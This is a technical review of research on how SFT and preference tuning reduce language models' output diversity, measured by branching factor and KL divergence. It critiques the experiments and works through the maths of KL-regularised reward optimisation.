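| Creative StoryGen | Write a story from a plot | Words of the plot, in steps of 25 |
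| Random Strings | Continue a string of random tokens | Tokens of the string, in steps of 15 |

MMLU has thousands of questions, while the story task has 11 plots. The news articles date from January to July 2024, after Llama 3's training data ends in late 2023, because a model that had memorised an article would have an artificially low BF. Yang and colleagues also tested whether prompts that resemble training data produce a lower BF. The correlation was negative for some models, positive for others and often weak, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the overall result.

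They then repeated parts of the experiment on OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and on a pair of 4-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They also added tasks in summarisation and in languages other than English. Aligned models had a lower BF here too, although the reduction was smaller in OLMo-2 than in the Llama models.

### How wide the gap is

Across whole answers, the base model's BF is typically two to five times the aligned model's. At the start of an answer, the ratio is often close to ten for strongly aligned models. Random Strings has the largest ratio of any task, at about ten even across the whole answer. This may be because a base model can continue the gibberish, which leaves many plausible tokens, whereas an aligned model might reply with a stock remark about not understanding the message.

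The most quoted figures, a BF of 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the aligned one, make more sense as a contrast between a base model and a strongly aligned one at the opening of an answer than as averages over whole answers. Yang and colleagues give them in the abstract as an example of the gap at the opening positions, but in an appendix as the average BF of base and aligned models. If they were typical averages over whole answers, the overall ratio would be ten, not two to five. Other results also suggest that 12 is too high for an average. For example, a base model had a BF of about 4 in a separate test on the story task.

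The gap between base and aligned models can also nearly disappear. On science questions from MMLU, at a temperature of 0.6, Yang and colleagues measured a BF of 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the aligned version. A low temperature sharpens both models' distributions, and worked solutions to exam questions probably contain many tokens that either model predicts with near certainty. So the range of two to five applies to particular tasks and sampling settings, and the effect could be much smaller under others.

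Even when the gap per token is widest at the start, most of the lost entropy may come later. Suppose the ratio is 10 for the first five tokens of a 200-token answer and 2 for the other 195. The opening then loses 5 × ln 10, or 11.5 nats, and the rest loses 195 × ln 2, or 135 nats, so the opening accounts for only about 8% of the total loss. The opening could still be important, because the first words may make the later text predictable, but a wider gap at the start isn't enough to show that they do.

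Part of the opening gap may also come from the prompt. Yang and colleagues ran the aligned models with their official chat templates, which are fixed markers that separate the user's message from the answer. Without such markers, a base model may split its first-token probability between answering the prompt and extending it. This can easily double BF. If the two are equally likely and each has four equally likely first tokens, with no overlap, the model has eight effective options instead of four. The doubling would disappear once the first token determined which one the model was doing, so it would exaggerate the gap where it is widest.

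A doubling is too small to explain a tenfold gap, though, and the worked examples in the MMLU prompts should make what comes next fairly predictable for a base model. Running the aligned models without the template, and the base models with a plain "Question" and "Answer" layout, would show how much the prompt format contributes to the gap.

### Tuning compared with other influences

Yang and colleagues compared how much alignment tuning, model size, model generation (Llama 2 or Llama 3) and prompt complexity affect BF. For each factor, they averaged BF at each setting, then averaged the absolute differences between settings. A factor's share of the impact is its average difference divided by the sum of the average differences for all four factors.

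In an invented example with two factors, tuning and size, a small base model has a BF of 6 and a large one has 5, while their aligned versions have 1.5 and 1.3. The base models average 5.5 and the aligned models 1.4, so the impact of tuning is 4.1. The small models average 3.75 and the large ones 3.15, so the impact of size is 0.6. Tuning accounts for 87% of the combined impact and size for 13%.

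For the Llama models, tuning alone reached or came close to 80% of the total on every task. Prompt complexity and model size came next for exam questions and news articles, while model generation came next for stories and writing tasks that banned certain words. Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference between generations comes from Llama 3's larger and more varied training data, but they didn't test this.

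The comparison strongly supports tuning as the main influence in this set of models, but the 80% figure isn't a general fact about language models, because a factor's share depends on how widely it varied in the comparison. If the smallest model had 1 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, size might have accounted for a larger share.

Averaging can also hide an influence that raises BF in some cases and lowers it in others. If a longer prompt raises BF by 1 in one model and lowers it by 1 in another, the averages stay the same and the formula gives prompt length an impact of zero. This is a concern here because Yang and colleagues found that prompt complexity had no consistent effect across models and tasks. More text from a news article generally lowered BF, as one would expect, but more banned words in Cognac raised it.

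### Why base models narrow as well

BF usually falls during an answer in both base and aligned models. The amount of material in the prompt mainly affects where BF starts and how fast it drops, and for a given task it ends at roughly the same level. The exception is a prompt with almost no information, which tends to produce a much shorter answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes the BF work, also plots a falling average entropy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU.

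Two separate effects therefore narrow the output. As a model conditions on more of its own text, its next-token distribution tends to concentrate, which Yang and colleagues call autoregressive self-narrowing. Alignment tuning also lowers BF throughout the answer and makes the early decline steeper. BF can still rise from one stretch to the next, and the theorem that justifies estimating BF from token surprises doesn't imply that entropy must fall.

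The Random Strings task provides some evidence for self-narrowing. BF falls even when the prompt is a string of random tokens, which, unlike a story, has no characters or plot that could make the continuation more predictable. The decline therefore doesn't require a meaningful prompt. Meaning could still play a part if the model writes coherent text after the random string. The model may instead fall into a repetitive pattern that is easy to continue.

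A more informative experiment changed the text that the model had in front of it. Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with the same number of random tokens and let the model continue from there. They compared BF at the same positions in ordinary answers, using three pairs of base and aligned models. BF jumped after the random tokens and then generally fell again as the model wrote more. Both base and aligned models behaved this way, but the aligned models stayed in a lower range and narrowed again faster. (The aligned Qwen3 model, whose BF is already close to 1, gave a less clear result.)

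If BF fell only because the model was further into its answer, the random tokens would have made no difference. The experiment rules out that explanation and shows that the decline isn't limited to aligned models. But it doesn't fully establish that the decline comes from the model reading its own text. Yang and colleagues write that they changed only the source of the opening, but they also changed whether it made sense. After 30 random tokens, any coherent sentence would make what comes next much more predictable, whoever wrote it. Replacing the opening with sensible text by a person or another model would separate the two possibilities. If BF stayed low, coherence would matter more than authorship.

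Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when surprising information arrives in the middle of a task. In their prompts, the model acts as an agent with a task, a current situation and a partial plan, and then receives one message from its environment. The four scenarios were a chess endgame, a warehouse robot, a programming bug and a rescue drone. In the robot scenario, the plan is to carry a fragile package down a corridor. In the control message, the robot has reached the corridor and the package is stable. In the adversarial message, a cart is blocking the way and the robot's grip is unstable. A third version replaces the message with random characters.

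Both the adversarial message and the random characters raised BF in the model's next output, compared with the control. The increase was largest for the less strongly aligned models and sometimes close to zero for the most strongly aligned ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that unexpected content can raise BF, and they explain the effect of banned words in Cognac the same way.

The random characters are better evidence for this than the adversarial messages, because an adversarial message can also increase the number of sensible options. When a cart blocks the corridor, the robot could wait, find another route or put the package down, so BF could rise because of these extra options and not because the message was surprising. In either case, strongly aligned models seem to react less to new information, at least in how many ways they might begin their response. This would be a drawback if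 they also tended to overlook good alternatives, but BF alone can't show whether the few remaining continuations are the right ones.

### Reasoning models at equal lengths

Differences in answer length particularly complicate comparisons with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Yang and colleagues therefore compared models at equal lengths on MMLU, computing BF from the first token up to each length. They compared two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with the aligned Llama 3 models of the same sizes. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by training Llama models on the output of its R1 model.

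The reasoning models had a lower BF at every length, including the shortest, so longer answers can't be the whole reason for their low BF. But the results don't show that reasoning models are more predictable at every *position*, because each BF is calculated from the first token onward and therefore includes any early difference.

For example, suppose a reasoning model has a BF of 1.1 over its first five tokens and 1.25 over the next 45, while an ordinary aligned model has a BF of 2 over the first five and 1.2 over the rest. The reasoning model is less predictable after the fifth token, yet its BF for all 50 tokens is 1.23, compared with 1.26 for the other model. A stock opening phrase could lower the reasoning model's overall BF in this way. Computing BF in separate windows, as Yang and colleagues did for the base and aligned models, would show whether the difference lasts beyond the opening.

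### Independent evidence on the first token

Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured how concentrated models' probabilities are at the first token of their answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They skipped blank space and control markers, so the first token was usually a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". In the aligned version of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the most likely first token had an average probability of 99.5%, while the base version's distribution was much flatter. That probability gives a BF of only about 1.03 to 1.05, depending on how the remaining 0.5% is divided.

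Some aligned models are less extreme. The most likely first token had an average probability of 65% in the aligned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 77% in the 72-billion-parameter one. In the more recent Qwen3.6-27B it was 97%. Kim and No also found that the probability rose further when they trained models with RLVR. They note, however, that the Gemma comparison can't show which stage of training caused the difference.

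The aligned Gemma model's strong preference for its most likely first token doesn't seem to help it get the right answer. It solved 96.66% of the problems when it started with that token, and 96.63% when Kim and No forced it to start with its 20th most likely token, which it would normally choose about three times in ten million. In the same test, the base model's accuracy fell from 70% to 55%. The base model's milder preference was therefore a better guide to which first tokens worked.

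The first token also affects how varied the rest of the answer is. Kim and No generated groups of answers, removed the first token from each and measured how much the rest differed in meaning. Answers that began with a token picked with equal probability from the 20 most likely were more varied than answers sampled in the usual way. This supports the idea that a narrow opening causes some of the later sameness. Answers that all began with the 20th most likely token were also more varied than ordinary ones, which variety in the first token can't explain. An unusual opening may put the model in a less familiar context where it has more options, much as the random tokens and unexpected messages did in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

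### How far the distributions move at each position

Other researchers have measured how much tuning changes the next-token distribution at each position. A common measure is the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is a token's probability in the tuned model and q its probability in the base model. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. It measures how much the distribution changes, not whether it narrows. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and tuning swaps them, BF stays at 1.38 but the KL divergence is 1.76 nats. A high divergence at the start of an answer is therefore compatible with the BF results but doesn't confirm them.

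Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made an influential early measurement in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared base and aligned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma models on 330 harmful requests. They gave both versions the same prewritten harmful answers and computed the divergence at every token. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later. However, aligned models nearly always refuse such requests, so the two versions were bound to disagree about the opening. The measurements at later tokens also come from text that the aligned model would hardly ever have produced.

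Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, avoided this second problem by using answers that the tuned model generated. They compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model, and again the divergence was highest in the early tokens and then declined. Their other experiments suggest that preference tuning may change the beginning of an answer most because the beginning contains most of the information about which answer people prefer. A reward model trained on only the first 40% of each answer was as good at identifying the better of two answers as one trained on full answers (76.4% and 75.9% accuracy on a standard test). With the first 25%, accuracy was still 69.9%.

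RLVR shows a similar pattern over much longer answers. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with two versions trained with RLVR, using problems from a difficult school maths competition. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. On average, the divergence was highest near the start, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end, where answers are formatted and finished. It was near zero at more than 83% of token positions in one version and more than 98% in the other.

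Individual answers varied a lot around these averages, with isolated points of high divergence throughout. The Qwen Pilot Team measured position as a fraction of the answer's length. In a 2,000-token answer, the first 1% is 20 tokens, so their "start" can be much longer than the five-token opening in the BF experiments.

The type of training affects how far the changes extend. When the Qwen Pilot Team examined a version of the same base model trained with SFT, the divergence was higher across the whole answer, though still highest near the start. Their results also show that divergence is a poor substitute for BF, because two training runs can alter the same kind of position and leave very different amounts of choice there. In a smaller model, they compared two limits on how far a single RLVR update can raise a token's probability. At the positions that changed most, the looser limit left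 the tuned model with more entropy.

Whether a tuned model diverges from its base model mainly in the first few tokens depends on what developers train it to do. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that trains reasoning models to think through whether a request is safe before they answer. On safety prompts, the divergence stayed high through the reasoning and the final answer, while on general prompts it stayed low. The method was designed to produce lasting changes on safety prompts, so it isn't typical of alignment tuning, but it shows that generating text one token at a time doesn't necessarily concentrate the divergence early.

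## What a low branching factor does to repeated sampling

A model with a low branching factor has few options at each step, so Yang and colleagues predict that sampling settings will matter less, repeated answers will agree more, and changing course late in an answer will make the answer worse.

The first prediction follows almost directly from how sampling works, since neither temperature nor truncation can change a very sharp distribution much. The second needs an extra assumption, that fewer ways to word an answer also means fewer different conclusions. The third doesn't follow from a low branching factor. If a model has few options left, a fresh continuation should look much like the old one and do no harm. A late change hurts only if the model has committed to a path and the alternatives to it are worse.

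### Loosening the sampling settings

To test the first prediction, Yang and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over 64 trials on 200 questions from MMLU-STEM, the science, technology, engineering and maths part of MMLU. The table shows how much accuracy fell between the default settings and those that allow the most randomness. The drops are relative, so a drop from 80% to 72% counts as 10%.

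| Models | Aligned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 31.5% |

At both sizes, the aligned model lost less than its base model, as predicted. But Yang and colleagues say aligned models typically lose less than 10%, and the 8-billion-parameter aligned model lost about twice that, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter base model.

Model size seems to affect these losses about as much as tuning does. On average, the aligned models' losses were 13.5 percentage points smaller than the base models', and the large models' losses were 14.7 points smaller than the small models'. In the earlier comparison, tuning affected BF far more than size did, so something other than BF must also affect how much a model loses under loose settings.

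One candidate is the probability that a model gives to bad tokens. Suppose one model has a 0.1% chance at each step of drawing a token that ruins its solution, and another has a 1% chance. Over 200 tokens, the first model avoids every such token 82% of the time and the second only 13% of the time. If the best token has all the remaining probability, truncation at p = 0.9 gives both models a BF of exactly 1, which hides a difference that a user would notice when sampling without truncation.

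Measuring the fall relative to a model's starting score also makes weaker models look more fragile. Losing ten points is a 12.5% fall for a model that starts at 80%, and a 20% fall for one that starts at 50%. This could explain part of the gap between the two model sizes, but probably not a sixfold difference between the aligned models.

### Majority votes

The second prediction concerns agreement. Majority voting samples several answers to a question and keeps the most common conclusion. Yang and colleagues measured how much its accuracy varied between runs. They again used 200 questions from MMLU-STEM, drew 64 samples per question at temperature 0.6 and p = 0.9, and repeated the calculation on 100 random resamplings of the data. The spreads below are standard deviations in percentage points.

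| Model | BF | 1 vote | 3 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.23 | 14.34 | 8.29 | 4.99 | 3.21 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 16.37 | 11.40 | 7.50 | 5.12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.31 | 27.78 | 19.53 | 13.22 | 9.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 | 27.10 | 20.91 | 13.93 | 9.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 31.54 | 24.64 | 17.30 | 12.90 |
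| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 36.41 | 29.78 | 20.43 | 14.05 |

Yang and colleagues call BF a strong predictor of the spread. It ranks models of the same size perfectly at every number of votes, but it fails across sizes. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have the same BF of 1.31, but at 16 votes their spreads are 9.23 and 12.90. The two DeepSeek models both have a BF of 1.23, but the smaller one's spread is almost three times the larger one's. A user who chose the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model over Llama-3-70B-Instruct for its lower BF would get less consistent results.

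Even the ranking within each size is weak evidence, because each group has only three models. Both groups also have the same order, from base to aligned to reasoning, so anything else that changed along with the training, such as accuracy, would predict the spread just as well.

Accuracy is a serious rival explanation because the spreads measure variation on individual questions. A single answer to one question scores either 0 or 100, so its standard deviation can be as high as 50 points. The average score over 200 independent questions has a standard deviation of at most about 3.5 points. The one-vote figures of 14 to 36 are well above that limit, so they must describe individual questions, presumably averaged over the test.

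For a single vote on one question, the spread depends only on how often the model is right. It is 14 points if the model is right 98% of the time, 30 points at 90% and 50 points at 50%. A model that reliably knows the answer will have a small spread however many ways it has of wording its solution. Larger models usually know more of the answers, which would explain why they are steadier at the same BF. (A model that is reliably wrong has a small spread too, so consistency is no proof of quality.)

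Answer length is another difficulty for the BF explanation. Yang and colleagues argue that reasoning models are stable because they have fewer likely variants of an answer, but the number of variants grows with length. A reasoning model's 1,000-token answer with a BF of 1.23 has a total entropy of 207 nats, compared with 74 nats for a 300-token answer with a BF of 1.28. The reasoning model therefore has far more likely variants, despite its lower BF. If its final answers still agree, the likelier reason is that many different chains of reasoning reach the same conclusion.

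Yang and colleagues also suggest that long reasoning helps by delaying the final answer until BF is low. This explanation allows for many different chains, but the delay can't be enough by itself, because a random mistake early in a chain can make a wrong answer completely certain by the end.

Voting can make up for much of the difference in spread between models. The 70-billion-parameter base model has a spread of 13.22 with eight votes, slightly less than the steadiest model in the table has with one vote (14.34).

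### Changing course partway through

To test the third prediction, Yang and colleagues cut the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers to MMLU questions at the 25th or 200th token and let the model sample a new continuation. Performance dropped substantially at both positions. They conclude that the model locks into a path as it writes, and that other paths are often worse as well as less likely.

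The conclusion about quality is doubtful because the new continuation comes from the model's own distribution. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time. If we cut every answer at token 200 and let the model finish it again under the same settings, each result is still an ordinary answer from that model, so on average 70% will be correct. The accuracy of single answers can fall only if something else differs between the two runs, such as the sampling settings or which answers were cut. If the researchers had cut only correct answers, for example, some of the new endings would be wrong.

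The scoring could also explain the drop. *Let it Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model of the same size and scored the answers by majority vote. Continuations that branched off early did better than those that branched off late. A majority vote can become less accurate even if individual answers don't, because answers with the same opening tend to make the same mistakes.

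Suppose that 60% of the time, a model picks a sound method that always leads to the right answer, and otherwise it picks a flawed method that always leads to the same wrong one. A majority vote over fifteen independently sampled answers will be right 79% of the time. If the fifteen answers instead continue a single opening that already contains the method, they will all agree, and the vote will be right only 60% of the time. Each answer is equally likely to be right in both cases, but the continuations all depend on one choice of method, so voting can't improve accuracy.

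A drop of this kind would still be evidence of commitment, meaning that the opening has largely settled the conclusion. It wouldn't support the claim that the alternatives are bad. Yang and colleagues use that claim to explain why beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers and extends each one, gains little with low-BF models. Their simpler reason, that there are few probable alternatives to keep, is enough to explain the small gain.

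A better test of quality would force the model to take an unlikely token at position 200 and then let it continue normally. Kim and No did this at the first token, and the aligned Gemma model's accuracy hardly changed. Forcing an unlikely token later in an answer might do more harm, since it could interrupt a calculation, but the resampling test can't measure how much.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a reasoning model settles on its answer. They measured the probabilities that models gave to possible answers at the end of each reasoning step. The models typically made a series of temporary guesses and then switched to a stable, confident answer, often within one step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

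The switch doesn't usually happen at the start. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to answer after each step of its reasoning. On problems it eventually got right, it had the correct answer after the first step less than 5% of the time, and accuracy rose gradually over later steps. BF, by contrast, is usually lowest relative to the base model in the first few tokens, so a stock opening isn't a sign that the model already has its answer.

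Both of these studies measure when an answer becomes available to the model, which can be much later than when it becomes inevitable. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 with no randomness will reach the same result every time, but it may be unable to state that result until it has done the working. Finding out when an answer becomes inevitable would require sampling many continuations from each point and checking how often their conclusions agree. The resampling test is close to this experiment, and would answer the question if researchers reported agreement instead of performance.

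### Exploring early

Yang and colleagues conclude from the resampling test that anyone who wants varied attempts should branch early, while the branching factor is still high. This holds even if late alternatives are good, because attempts that share less text are less likely to share a mistake.

*Let it Calm* turns the lesson into a sampling method, exploratory annealed decoding, which starts an answer at a high temperature and lowers it as the model writes. With the default settings for small models, the temperature at token t is

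T = max(2.2 − exp(t/d), 0.1),

where d controls how slowly the temperature falls. It starts at 1.2. With d = 25, it falls below 1 by the fifth token and reaches the minimum of 0.1 by the nineteenth, so the model writes nearly all of a long answer with very little randomness. The method can also hold the temperature at 1 over the first few tokens, where models often write a stock phrase or repeat the question.

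The main use is in RLVR, where a model has nothing to learn from if all its attempts at a problem fail. Answers tend to get longer during this training, so d increases by 5 each training step. After 100 steps, the temperature stays above 1 for about 96 tokens.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on maths problems and compared annealing with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. With annealing, the models were more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a minimum temperature of 0.8 also improved. The worst of the 16 attempts improved too, but this gain lasted only when the researchers reweighted the training data to correct for the altered sampling. The advantage over fixed temperatures shrank when the models made 16 attempts per problem during training instead of the usual four or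 eight, presumably because more attempts provide some of the same variety.

Annealing also helped without any training. When existing Qwen2.5 models answered by majority vote, it beat a fixed temperature for most numbers of votes. These runs used d = 25, so most of the randomness was in the first twenty tokens or so. This gives some support to the idea that early variety is enough to produce usefully different attempts. But annealing also makes the rest of the answer much less random than a fixed temperature of 0.6 would, and the resulting drop in careless errors could improve the vote even if the varied openings made no difference.

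In his dissertation, Yang tests a reverse schedule, in which the temperature rises during the answer. This control might have separated these explanations. It did not beat ordinary sampling, and he takes this as confirmation that the temperature has to fall. However, his formula for the reverse schedule is min(0.1 + exp(t/d), 1.2) with the same settings, so the temperature only rises from 1.1 to 1.2 and is practically fixed at a high value. A real reversal would start near 0.1. Another useful control would keep the low temperature for the later tokens and remove only the high temperature at the start.

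The dissertation adds a harder test, in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model trained with annealing did better on the 2024 AIME, a school maths competition, than one trained with ordinary temperature sampling. It also corrects the theory. *Let it Calm* presents the fall in entropy during an answer as a consequence of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Yang now treats the theorem only as a motivation. A model could open with a fixed phrase and then choose freely, consistent with the theorem, and the best place for it to explore would be after the phrase.

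## Which training steps narrow the output, and why

Comparing a base model with its aligned version shows only the combined effect of several training steps. To separate their effects, researchers need the intermediate versions, which most developers don't release. Yang and colleagues found two sets of models that include them and measured the branching factor after each step on their story-writing task.

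### Branching factor by stage

In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, SFT lowered BF by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering BF by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. The other set came from RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, two projects that publish preference-tuning recipes and software. In that set, SFT lowered BF from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. For a 20-token answer, SFT therefore divided the effective number of answers by about 50,000, and preference tuning divided it by another five.

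Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used a different measure on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. They had the model write poems at successive stages of its training and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO.

| Model | Measure | Fall at SFT | Fall at preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
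| OLMo-2 7B | BF, stories | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo-2 13B | BF, stories | 14.9% | 25.6% |
| RLHFlow/OpenRLHF | BF, stories | 42% | 8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Difference in meaning, poems | 54% | 48% |

SFT had the larger effect in three of the four cases. Yang and colleagues call the RLHFlow result consistent with the OLMo-2 trend, but it matches only the smaller OLMo-2 model. Their more cautious conclusion, that the relative effect of each step depends on the training recipe and model size, fits the evidence better. Even the effect of size is a guess, because there was only one training run at each of two sizes.

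SFT also comes first, when there is the most variety to remove. The RLHFlow base model had an entropy of 1.40 nats per token, and its SFT version had 0.85. A small drop at the second stage therefore doesn't mean that preference tuning has a weak effect. Applying it directly to the base model would be a fairer test. In West and Potts's random-number task, the version trained with SFT alone stayed closer to uniform than the other aligned models, which also suggests that SFT isn't responsible for all of the narrowing.

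The RLHFlow set includes a version trained with iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects new preferences on the current model's answers. It kept a higher BF than the versions trained with ordinary DPO or PPO. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because iterative DPO is more "online", meaning that it learns from what the model currently writes, and they class both DPO and PPO as offline. But PPO is also online, since it samples answers from the current model throughout training, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons. If fresh samples were enough to preserve variety, PPO should have kept more of it than DPO, but both ended at a BF of 2.17.

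### Why imitation narrows a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the example answer. Suppose a base model gives each of four equally good answers a probability of 25%, and the training data contains one of them. The loss on this example is 1.39 nats, and it falls to zero only when the model gives the example all the probability, leaving none for the other three answers. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, cite the loss's failure to account for other plausible answers as one reason tuned models lose variety.

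The same loss preserves variety if the examples contain it. Suppose two answers to a prompt appear equally often in the data. A model that gives each 50% has an average loss of 0.69 nats, while a model with a 90/10 split has a loss of 1.20. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this in terms of KL divergence. SFT minimises the "forward" divergence, which is large where the examples have probability and the model doesn't, so the model tends to spread its probability over everything in the data.

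Few datasets contain several answers to the same prompt, but a model also learns from similar prompts. If a thousand requests for poems are each paired with a different kind of poem, the model can learn to vary its poems. Narrowing is more likely when the examples resemble each other, which may happen when one or two models wrote them all, as in Olmo 3's reasoning data. It is also more likely when training repeats the examples until the model has memorised them.

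Some of the narrowing is also intended, since SFT teaches a model to reliably answer a question rather than continue writing it, which leaves fewer plausible first tokens. BF can't distinguish this from a loss of good answers. To separate the two effects, researchers could run SFT twice on the same prompts, once with one answer per prompt and once with ten varied answers per prompt. Both models would learn to answer questions, so a difference in BF would come from the variety of the examples.

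### The optimum of a reward with a KL penalty

Preference tuning has no single answer to copy. In RLHF, the aim is a high reward without moving too far from the reference model. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to a complete answer y, π(y) for the tuned model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Training tries to maximise

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

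where the first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. Without the penalty, a model could do no better than always give the answer with the highest reward. With the penalty, the best distribution is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

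The proof takes only a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in J makes the π₀ terms cancel and leaves

J = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π\*(y)).

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. Z doesn't depend on π, so J is highest when π = π\*. The appendix to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out the same equivalence between maximising the penalised reward and matching a target distribution.

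For example, a model might have four possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. The table gives the effective number of answers at the optimum, first with the reward on the most likely answer and then on the least likely one.

| β | New probabilities, most likely answer rewarded | Effective answers | Effective answers, least likely answer rewarded |
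|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 0.64, 0.18, 0.12, 0.06 | 2.75 | 3.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 | 1.87 | 3.56 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 on the first | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a weak penalty, the model in practice gives only the answer with the highest reward. With a stronger penalty, the result depends on whether the rewarded answers were already likely. At β = 1, rewarding the least likely answer makes the distribution more even and raises the effective number of answers. Training on rewards therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's output, but it will tend to if people prefer what the model already writes most often.

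If all four answers get the same reward, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for each and cancels, so the distribution doesn't change at any β. If only the first two get a reward of 1, then at β = 0.1 they end up with 57% and 43% of the probability, still in a ratio of four to three. The effective number of answers falls to 1.98, but only because the model has lost the two that got no reward.

DPO's training objective comes from the same formula. Given the same preferences and the same β, DPO and PPO would have the same optimal distribution, which may be why they reached the same BF in the RLHFlow models. But training runs stop before they reach it, so the match could be a coincidence.

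The formula also casts doubt on a second part of Yang and colleagues' explanation for iterative DPO, that it regularly replaces the reference model with the latest version. Each replacement should narrow the output if the rewards stay the same. The second round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so two rounds at β = 0.5 have the same result as one round at 0.25. In the example where the most likely answer is rewarded, the effective number falls from 3.60 to 1.87 and then to 1.16. If iterative DPO does preserve variety, the more likely cause is the new preferences, which could favour different answers in each round, or a training run that stopped further from its optimum.

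Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets the formula as Bayesian inference. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of evidence that people want a given answer, and the tuned model is the updated belief. Tuning under this formula only reweights answers that the base model could already give, which seems to support the selection view. But at β = 0.01, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 10⁴³, enough to make an answer dominant even if the base model would never produce it in practice. The formula alone therefore doesn't establish whether tuning selects or reshapes behaviour. What a model learns also depends on which answers appear during training.

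### Whether the objective itself causes collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that lost variety is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set, and would occur even with perfect training. (Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's output on one or a few kinds of answer.) Their main tool is the ratio between two answers at the optimum, in which Z cancels:

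ln(π\*(a)/π\*(b)) = ln(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

Small differences in reward therefore become exponentially large differences in probability. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the better one becomes about 10⁴³ times more likely. Few reward models can score poems precisely enough to justify such a ratio. Two excellent poems will rarely get the same score, and at a low β the optimal policy gives nearly all the probability to the one that scores slightly higher.

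The ratio also depends on β, which determines whether the more familiar answer or the better one becomes more likely. Suppose the answer with an old probability of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.75 and the one with 0.1 gets a reward of 1. They end up equally likely when β is 0.25/ln 4, or about 0.18. A larger β favours the more familiar answer, and a smaller β favours the better one. A developer who wants the model to give both answers often has to set β close to 0.18, and with thousands of possible answers no single value will balance them all.

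*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that starts with a positive probability keeps one. The two conclusions are compatible, since an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still technically possible. GX-Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires all high-reward answers to have a high probability, is more useful to anyone who samples a model a hundred times.

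Reinforcement learning narrows output because of the target distribution, π\*, rather than the divergence it minimises, according to GX-Chen and colleagues. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the "reverse" KL divergence, Σ π ln(π/π\*), which textbooks often describe as favouring one peak of the target over the others. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this happens when the model is too simple to match the target. If the target has two equal peaks and the model can represent both, the divergence reaches zero only when the model covers both, and a language model is flexible enough to represent a great variety of distributions. The usual contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning also implies that preference tuning is the main cause of narrowing, which is true of only one of the four models in the first table.

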